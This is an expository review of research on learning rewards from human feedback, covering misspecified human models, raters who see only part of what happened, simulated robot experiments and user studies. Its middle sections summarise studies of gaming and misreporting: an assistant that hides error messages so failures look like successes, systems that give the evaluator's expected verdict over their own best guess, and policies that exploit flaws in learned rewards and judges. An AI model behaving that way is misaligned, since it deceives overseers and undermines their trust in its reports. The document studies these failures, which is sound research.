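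None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is the value now of a point received one step later. Suppose the designers assume a rate of 0.99 and find a reward that fits the demonstrations. They could add 99 points for entering a certain room and subtract 100 for leaving it at the next step. The two changes cancel at a rate of 0.99, so the new reward fits equally well, and no demonstration can rule it out. But if the person's real rate is 0.98, losing 100 points a step later is equivalent to losing only 98 now, and each visit to the room brings a net gain of 1. With changes a thousand times larger, the gain is 1,000, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

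The standard models are just as sensitive to wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. Both results matter most for robots that learn from demonstrations. A rater who compares two finished chatbot answers makes a single choice, so no discount rate is involved.

### How much a small error matters

No human model will ever be perfect, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) opens by asking whether a mostly accurate human model is enough for a mostly accurate reward. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

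Skalse and Abate (2024) stated the later result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* using a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are reversed. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learned reward almost 0.5 from the true one, which is about the distance between unrelated rewards. The room example shows why, since a smaller error in the rate does the same damage when the additions are larger.

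They also showed that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If A is worth 0.02 more than B, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 50.5% of the time. If A is worth 0.02 less, they pick it 49.5% of the time. A human model that is wrong by one percentage point could therefore lead the designers to rank the options in the wrong order. This error matters little if the person chooses almost at random because they hardly care, but they may instead care a great deal and choose carelessly. The designers cannot tell which from the choices alone, because a lower β has the same effect on choices as smaller rewards.

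Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they began with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, any set of demonstrations could have come from a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward's parameters can exceed half its maximum possible value.

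The proof constructs a person with a bizarre bias. In a simple version, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the person prefers numbers near 0 except for a very strong attraction to a tiny interval around 1. If the only demonstration falls in that interval, the learner infers that the person likes high numbers. The interval has to be so narrow that the person almost never chooses inside it; otherwise, their overall behaviour would differ noticeably from the model. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the case unlikely in practice.

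Their positive result limits the error under two assumptions:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. A more accurate human model reduces the divergence, which lowers the upper limit on the error. Because the limit applies to the squared error, halving the error may require cutting the divergence to a quarter.

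One assumption is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the reward's parameters change, with curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues found that this can fail even on a grid of nine squares. In their example, moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of moving up falls and then rises.

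The size of c matters too. For a Bradley-Terry model with one weight and a feature difference of 1, c is about 0.1 if score gaps stay below 2, which makes the multiplier 2/c about 19. If gaps reach 5, the multiplier is about 300. With two weights, a single comparison fails the condition, because both weights can change without changing the score gap or the probability. A varied set of comparisons can supply the missing curvature, but the assumption applies to each choice separately.

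Hong and colleagues also tested the error in practice, first with simulated people who overestimated their control, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task. They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed human model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily. Each test inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so no second feature could be confused with it.

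Skalse and Abate object to both the assumptions and the measure of error. They point out that in most real problems, many rewards fit the data equally well, and that two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders even when the squared distance between them is tiny, as with the gaps of 0.02 and −0.02. They concede that their own analysis is a worst case, in which one bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee, and that restricting the possible rewards might remove such pairs.

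It is therefore still an open question how worrying human-model error is, and the answer depends largely on which rewards the designers allow. A robot whose reward has a few hand-picked features cannot represent a huge bonus for entering an arbitrary room, so Hong and colleagues' results apply better to it. A neural network can represent almost any reward, and nobody has proved that training will avoid the bad ones.

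### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The person in the peanut example did not see every option. Raters may also not see everything the system did, as with the assistant that broke into a restaurant's booking system. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns when this happens. It assumes that raters see part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose Boltzmann-rationally based on the reward they expect. But the designers fit the reward model as if the raters had seen everything.

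With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns how good each behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and that a user who sees no error message believes there is an 80% chance of success. The learned scores are as follows:

| What the assistant does | True reward | Learned score |
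|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | −1 | −1 |
| Fails and hides the error | −1 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds with a short log | 1 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds with a long, tedious log | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A failure with a hidden error gets the same score as a real success, because the user sees the same thing in both cases. The long log wastes the user's time, a loss of 0.1, but it raises the user's confidence in success to 95%, so it gets the highest score.

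Lang and colleagues call hiding the error "deceptive inflation", because the behaviour looks better than it is. They call the long log "overjustification", because the assistant gives up some real value to make a good impression. They proved that any policy that is optimal for the learned score but not for the true reward must do at least one of these things, compared with the truly best policy. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

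A behaviour's learned score equals its true reward, plus any overestimate by raters, minus any underestimate. So a policy with a lower true reward than the best policy can match or beat its score only if raters overestimate the worse policy more or underestimate it less.

This can happen even when the raters' beliefs are reasonable. Their 80% belief may have been accurate for the assistant before training. Training then makes hidden failures more common, and raters who have not noticed the change will keep approving them. The problem would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the current policy behaved, but Lang and colleagues regard that as unrealistic. Designers can also model the raters' beliefs, but even a correct model sometimes leaves the reward ambiguous.

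### Mistakes that a policy can learn

Evaluators may also see everything and still judge it wrongly. Whether this matters depends on the pattern of their mistakes. Suppose evaluators check whether an AI system has correctly labelled 1,000 programs as working or broken, and they are 98% accurate, so they are wrong about 20 programs. If the mistakes are random, the system cannot predict them, and the true label remains its best answer. But if all 20 are broken programs with the same subtle timing bug, a system that recognises the bug earns more reward by labelling those programs as working.

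Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a mistake learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every system that always maximises its expected reward will give the answer the evaluator would approve, even when its own best guess is different. More feedback of the same kind only makes the evaluators' mistakes easier to learn.

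The theorem applies to systems that get a reward for matching the evaluator's verdict and whose answers affect nothing else. Real systems maximise reward imperfectly, and one that has not noticed the timing bug will not exploit the evaluators' failure to see it. The problem should therefore get worse as systems become more capable.

Perfect evaluation during training does not remove the risk. Friedl and colleagues also consider evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some on harder questions later. During training, the truth and the evaluator's verdict always agree, so a system that reports its honest best guess and one that predicts the verdict earn the same reward. Training that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce either. The evaluator's approval is then a confounder for the truth, like a spurious feature that always changes together with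 an intended one. The theorem does not show how likely each outcome is, and developers might favour the honest system by examining how a system works internally.

### Raters who want different things

Raters can judge everything correctly and still produce misleading data if they have different aims. Lang and colleagues contrast their setting with that of Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in which the learning algorithm lacks information, such as which rater made each choice. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices treats them as if one person with one reward function had made them all.

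Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. All raters choose according to their ranking, and each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Pair | Share choosing the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first even though most raters prefer A to B. When every pair is equally common, the fit has to match each answer's total share of wins, and B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would come first, so including an answer that no rater ranks first can change which answer the policy learns to give.

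Pooling also hides how much people care. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, with a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer the gentle one, with a gap of 10. With β = 1, the blunt answer wins 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it slightly higher, even though the gentle answer's average reward across raters is 2.8 higher. A rater with a gap of 10 already picks the gentle answer almost every time, so a larger gap would barely change the data.

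## Simulated robots with a known reward

The theory shows how a learned reward can go wrong but not how often it does. Simulation is the cleanest test because the researchers write the intended reward. A program uses that reward to label comparisons, and the reward model learns from the labels alone. After a policy has trained on the reward model, the researchers can score it with the intended reward and measure how far it falls short. Nobody can score a policy this way for a real user. The program also makes no labelling mistakes unless the researchers add them, which lets the researchers rule out bad labels as the cause of a failure.

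### The same problem in imitation

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described the problem in systems that copy an expert's actions, before anyone had studied it systematically in reward models. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network given images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's recorded actions well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. It drives better when the dashboard is hidden, because it then has to rely on the view of the road.

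In a Pong experiment, researchers printed the player's previous action on the screen. The network that saw it predicted the expert's moves better but played worse than one that did not. In an earlier experiment with a driving video game, a policy that knew the car's past positions also predicted the expert better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

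Researchers have since found many similar cases. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" because each case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to the expert during training.

### Accurate reward models, poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, carried out the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. Their main experiment used three simulated tasks:

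- **Reacher:** an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target.
- **Feeding:** a robot arm has to carry food on a spoon to a person's mouth.
- **Itch scratching:** a robot arm has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. This gave 324 recordings, ranging from expert to fully random behavior. They compared every pair of recordings, 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 in total, and preferred the one with the higher true reward. The reward model trained on these comparisons was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They then trained a policy on the model's scores for a million steps.

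Tien and colleagues ran three checks for reward misidentification. The reward model had to predict the choices in 1,770 new comparisons well, the policy trained on it had to do badly under the true reward, and the reward model had to score that policy above one trained on the true reward. Without this last result, the reward model might be fine, and reinforcement learning might have failed to find the behaviour the model scored highest.

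All three tasks met these conditions. Success below is the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned score of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

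In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons earned only about a third as much true reward as the expert. Comparing their scores under the learned reward shows that the fault lay in policy training, because the reward model gave the expert 816 and the policy 191. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. The reward model misidentified the reward only when it had 780 comparisons.

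### What the robots did

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the training recordings, faster joints coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the score at ordinary speeds, but it added a lot at the speeds the policy reached, which were far outside the training data. The reward model had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one touching the target, but it scored a folded arm that also spun higher than either.

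The feeding robot pushed the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the reward model learned to use the spoon's signed position instead of its distance from the mouth. If position is measured in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, the true reward is highest at 0 and equally low at −20 and +20. A learned reward that rises steadily with position correctly ranks 0 above −20, but it ranks +20 above both. Position is a relevant feature, because the true reward depends on where the spoon is, but the reward model learned the wrong function of it.

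The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while keeping the tool near the itch. Its reward model put too much weight on the commands to two of the arm's joints and failed to distinguish signed position from distance.

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. Feeding success rose from 0.06 with the smallest dataset to 0.60 with the largest. Reacher success rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, while the average true reward fell from −13 to −43. Scratching success stayed near zero throughout.

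More data could help more than these results show. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about eight times as many recordings, all made by adding random actions to an expert's behavior. Few if any of those recordings would show a spoon behind someone's head, however many pairs the researchers formed from them.

### Irrelevant inputs and larger networks

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what made the problem worse. They began with distractor features, inputs that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort the arm uses, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these inputs improved the policy dramatically, and the policy did worse the more of them remained. Test accuracy changed only slightly.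 Removing distractors did not help with feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position, an input the reward model needs.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, which develops a method that learns from stated reasons. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training data the larger cube was always the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model still preferred the right behaviour.

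| Task and input | Accuracy, original colours | Accuracy, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up, numerical input | 98% | 54% |
| Pushing, numerical input | 100% | 99% |
| Pulling, numerical input | 100% | 87% |
| Pulling, camera images | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% is far below chance, so the reward model that saw images was choosing almost entirely by colour. Size and colour predicted the training labels equally well, so the data cannot explain why some reward models relied on size and others on colour. A likely reason is that colour is much easier than size to detect in an image. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved the ordinary method only marginally. Theory predicts this, because size and colour never varied separately.

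Larger networks did not reliably help in Tien and colleagues' experiments either. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. In Reacher, a larger network helped at first, but the largest did worse than the smallest. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies.

### Imperfect raters

To study label noise, Tien and colleagues replaced the perfect labeller with four simulated raters:

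- One was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.
- One was short-sighted, and gave each earlier step 1% less weight than the next.
- One skipped any pair in which both behaviours were bad.
- One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The policies did much worse, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For the Boltzmann-rational rater and the rater who skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

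The result for the Boltzmann-rational rater is surprising because the Bradley-Terry model describes that rater exactly, and the rater disagreed with the true reward in fewer than 3% of pairs. In theory, a correct model of the rater leads to the true reward, but only with suitable data, a suitable network and enough training, so at least one of these must have been missing. In one test, more comparisons from this rater seemed to make the policy worse.

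The rater who skipped pairs never made a wrong choice, but skipping removed the comparisons between bad behaviours that would have taught the reward model how those behaviours differ. Missing comparisons can therefore cause a reward model to learn the wrong reward even when every label is correct.

### Hidden and complicated features

A reward model may also lack information that the true reward depends on. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. It still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward, which accounts for the food, succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food either.

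The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the reward model that could observe the food led to a success rate of 0.97 in this experiment and 0.60 in the main one. Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the positions and forces needed to work this out, but it still failed, even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect labels. Tien and colleagues suspect that it is easier for the network to learn to use a few features that correlate with reward throughout a recording than to learn a rule in which each feature matters only in certain circumstances. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had just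 happened, but they could add it only because they already knew what counted as a scratch.

### Why the learned reward looked right

To find out where the learned rewards went wrong, Tien and colleagues used EPIC. It measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations, ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best. They computed each learned reward's distance from the true reward, first on the training recordings and then on the trained policy's behavior.

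| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, Boltzmann-rational rater | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both pairs, the reward model that was closer to the true reward on the training data was further from it on the policy's data. The differences in the feeding rows are small and come from only three runs. The gap between the two kinds of data is much larger in the network rows. A larger network can match the true reward more closely on behaviour like the recordings and still give very wrong scores on other behaviour, which policy training tends to produce.

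Hiding the food, by contrast, raised the distance even on the training data, from 0.17 when the reward model could observe everything to 0.68. Developers could not use this as a warning outside a simulation, because calculating the distance requires the true reward.

### Staying close to the data

Tien and colleagues tried penalising policies for straying from the reward model's training data, but the policies did worse than without a penalty. They trained a classifier to tell that data from the behaviour of policies trained on the learned reward. They then used the classifier to estimate how far a new policy had strayed, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10. The classifier was also learned, and they did not update it during policy training, so the policy could exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the reward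 model's.

Such penalties can work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also used a classifier to penalise a policy for visiting unusual states and taking unusual actions. Their penalty improved true reward in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF. One difference is that they kept the policy close to a base policy suited to each task, whereas Tien and colleagues kept it close to recordings that ranged from expert behaviour to random movement, which did not guarantee good behaviour.

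Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which helped Christiano and colleagues in Pong. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round they compared ten recordings from the latest policy with one another and with the old recordings, then briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still did badly. Longer retraining in each round might have worked better, but they did not test this.

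Even when a policy trained this way does well, its reward model may be wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons while a policy trained, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues think this happened because most of the comparisons then showed good running, which gave the reward model little information about how to improve on bad running. A new policy needed this information to learn to run, while the original policy no longer needed it once it could run.

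### The role of chance

Two reward models trained in the same way can also learn different things. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to study this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Agents in the recordings often go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success. A reward model that relies on calm water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere. The other tasks use misleading positions or colours. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

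In one of the water tasks, the agent had to cross a row of lava. With 300 comparisons, the ordinary method earned an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. That average combines runs where the method learned the goal with runs where it learned the misleading cue. In a separate test, the ordinary method failed in 6 of 25 runs, while Chen and colleagues' method, which selects informative recordings and ranks them, failed in 2 of 25. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

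Increasing the data to 1,500 comparisons made the ordinary method as consistent as the new one. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, but their method used 150 initial comparisons and another 150 for ranking, so the ordinary method needed five times as many answers. Extra comparisons can help in these tasks because the cue and the goal sometimes do not match in training, whereas they always matched for Hwang and colleagues' cubes.

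### Larger reward models

None of these experiments used human labellers. Tien and colleagues' four raters were formulas, and real people may make mistakes that the formulas don't describe. Their networks were also tiny by current standards, and they mostly collected their data once, before policy training began. More recent work has tested much larger reward models.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores a robot's camera images against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

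A developer could easily miss this, because success went up and, before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the attempts achieved very little. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The exponential formula for the best policy under the usual penalty explains why both outcomes increased. When the penalty is strong, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore made wrong-drawer failures more common, even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes.

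Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, they predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. Their predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of them after training. When they ran the drawer policies on a physical robot, it opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and in 10% after training on the simulator's record.

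A fixed model can also become less reliable when the policy never trains on the model's scores. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a vision-language model judge whether a simulated robot had placed a cube in a tray. The robot learned only from the simulator's record of success, so training did not reward it for fooling the judge. The trained policy succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an untrained policy. When the robot failed by holding the cube over the tray without letting go, the judge wrongly accepted 31% of the untrained policy's failures and 50% of the trained policy's.

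The trained robot failed much less often, so the share of all attempts in which the judge missed this failure fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But when it did fail this way, it more often held the cube below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures below the rim and none of 160 above it. Updating the robot's controller without selecting successful attempts already raised the acceptance rate to 41%, so part of the change came from the update method. A test on the untrained robot's failures would have overestimated how many of the trained robot's failures the judge could catch.

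## Studies of people teaching robots

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods introduced between 2012 and 2024. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on anyone but themselves.

When people give the feedback, researchers can't directly observe the reward those people intend. In most of the studies below, researchers therefore told participants what to aim for, often with points or money attached, so that they could measure how far the robot's behaviour or conclusion was from that aim. But participants were then teaching somebody else's wishes, which are probably simpler and clearer than their own.

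### Pushing a robot's arm

Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance and resume their original behaviour when it ends. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats pushes as information about what the person wants.

Their robot chooses the path with the lowest cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table and its closeness to a laptop. After a push, the method bends the planned path, takes the bent path to be what the person wanted, and changes every weight:

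new weight = old weight − α × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose α is 0.5, the feature is the cup's average height in decimetres, and its weight starts at 0. Someone pushes the arm down, and the average height falls from 4 to 3. The weight rises to 0.5, so the robot now penalizes height and plans a lower path for the rest of the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot that learned this way needed fewer corrections than one that only bent its path.

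The rule comes from a Boltzmann-rational human model in which people weigh a better path against the effort of pushing. It also assumes that the robot's features can explain every push, which is false when a person cares about something the robot has no feature for.

Suppose the robot holds a full cup at an angle, and its only feature is height. Someone twists the robot's wrist to level the cup, which also raises the hand a little, from 4 to 4.2. The rule lowers the weight on height by 0.1, as if the person had asked for a higher path. The robot moves up, with the cup still tilted. The person now has two things to correct, and each new push changes the weight on height again. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which corrections to the cup's angle make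 the robot's path oscillate.

Bobu and colleagues first measured unintended learning in recorded pushes. Twelve people pushed a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup, each time trying to correct only the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The researchers then calculated what the robot would have learned from each push with different lists of features. Even when the list left out the feature that the person meant to correct, the push changed the listed features enough to cause substantial unintended learning. They also note that people tend to correct more than one feature by accident.

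Another 12 people then taught the robot while it was learning. The researchers showed them the robot's faulty path and the path they should teach. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. It had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants used both the ordinary rule and a version that learns less from pushes its features can't explain. The two versions came equally close to the target behaviour when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991), but the ordinary rule ended further from it when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001).

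Participants also reported more unwanted changes under the ordinary rule, and more need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). They did not rate that rule significantly worse at completing the task as they wanted (p = 0.35).

Twelve people were enough to detect this difference because each tried both versions, which removes much of the variation between people. But the researchers chose which features to leave out, so we can't estimate from this study how often a household robot would lack one. A sample of 12 is also too small to rule out problems that affect a minority. If none of 12 people has a certain difficulty, up to 22% of the population could still have it, at 95% confidence.

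### Guiding the arm by hand

Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to move the robot's arm by hand to demonstrate carrying a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model had three features: efficiency of movement, height above the table and distance from the laptop.

When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. With so few people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

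The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some people happened to steer well clear of the laptop too, and the robot confidently inferred that they wanted to protect the laptop. Distance from the laptop was confounded with distance from the body. Other people took a short route past the laptop, and the robot was rightly unsure what they wanted. A robot can therefore detect that it lacks a feature only when none of its other features fits the demonstrations.

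The third request was to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The feature added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best path lowered the cup to table level immediately and kept it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural. The robot treated this difference as noise. It could not tell what the person wanted from a single demonstration, but it could infer the right weight from all 12 together, probably because no other feature explained the gradual descent better.

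### Doing a task and teaching it

People who know a robot is watching may act differently from people who are just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot mistakes one kind of behavior for the other.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose it starts at 50%. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass, to show that it is fine. The robot now sees a person on the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just walking, the probability that grass is allowed falls to

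0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 33%

If the robot assumes that the person is teaching, the probability that they don't mind the grass falls to zero. This conclusion is too strong if the person was just walking, because half of the people who don't mind the grass take the pavement anyway. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker is a milder error, which leaves the probability at 33% when the robot could have been certain that the person minds the grass.

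Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share a goal. A literal robot, which assumes that people are just doing the task, makes the best possible use of ordinary behaviour, so with an ordinary person it does at least as well as a robot that expects lessons. A teacher's demonstrations are at least as useful to the literal robot as an ordinary person's. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a lesson-expecting robot with an ordinary person.

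They tested this on demonstrations from 60 people whom other researchers had recruited online. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or cost 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others were told that another person would learn from their demonstration and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. These teachers more often visited several safe colours, and looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

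As the theorem predicts, mistaking ordinary behaviour for lessons did more harm than the reverse. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. The lesson-expecting robot was more accurate when simulated teachers followed its human model exactly, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model. The model was a leading one from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations.

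Some of the teachers probably weren't teaching much, since the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the lesson-expecting robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which is still above the literal robot's, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

A more accurate human model did not help either. A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain with a small example how better prediction can even lead to worse inference. People have one of two aims and take one of three actions:

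| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with aim 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with aim 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only action 2 is ambiguous. In the first model, people take it a third of the time under either aim, which matches the data exactly. Action 2 then leaves the two aims equally likely, so the model assigns a joint probability of 12.5% to the true aims of the three people who took it. The second model wrongly assumes that people with aim 2 take action 2 two thirds of the time. This makes the observed actions only a quarter as probable as in the first model, but it also makes action 2 evidence for aim 2, which was the true aim of two of the three people. The joint probability rises to 14.8%. Both models assume that the aims are equally common, but aim 2 is twice as common in the data. The second model's error helps because it partly corrects for this.

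This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' positive result, which concerns only the upper limit on the error, because the actual error can rise while that limit falls.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

A person may also give sensible feedback based on a false belief. Suppose the short route to a goal passes three tiles beside holes, and a detour adds six steps, each of which loses 1 point. Falling into a hole loses 100 points. Someone who believes that each of those tiles carries a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole expects to fall with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so they sensibly choose the detour. But if the ground is firm and the robot assumes that the person knows this, the person seems to have lost six points needlessly. The robot can infer that the person dislikes being near holes by at least 2 points a tile, and it will then take unnecessary detours.

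Theory shows that learned rewards are very sensitive to such errors. To test whether people's feedback depends on their beliefs in this way, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped a cartoon elf plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. Some saw maps with dry grass and others saw ice and snow. The researchers then told a random half that the ground was stable and the rest that it was extremely slippery. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the outcome.

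Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground.

Telling participants that the ground was stable shifted this score towards the riskier routes by about one standard deviation (1.07 with grass and 0.99 with ice). The statistical analysis attributes 0.59 and 0.33 of these shifts to the change in people's slip ratings, which leaves the rest unexplained. Perhaps a single rating measured beliefs too crudely, or participants took the text as a hint about what to do, although the researchers had tried to avoid this by wording it as a description of the ground. The researchers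 found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem.

The sample was large for this field, but 97% of participants had ties to one university, and their average age was 20. The two descriptions were also extreme opposites, and real misconceptions are usually subtler.

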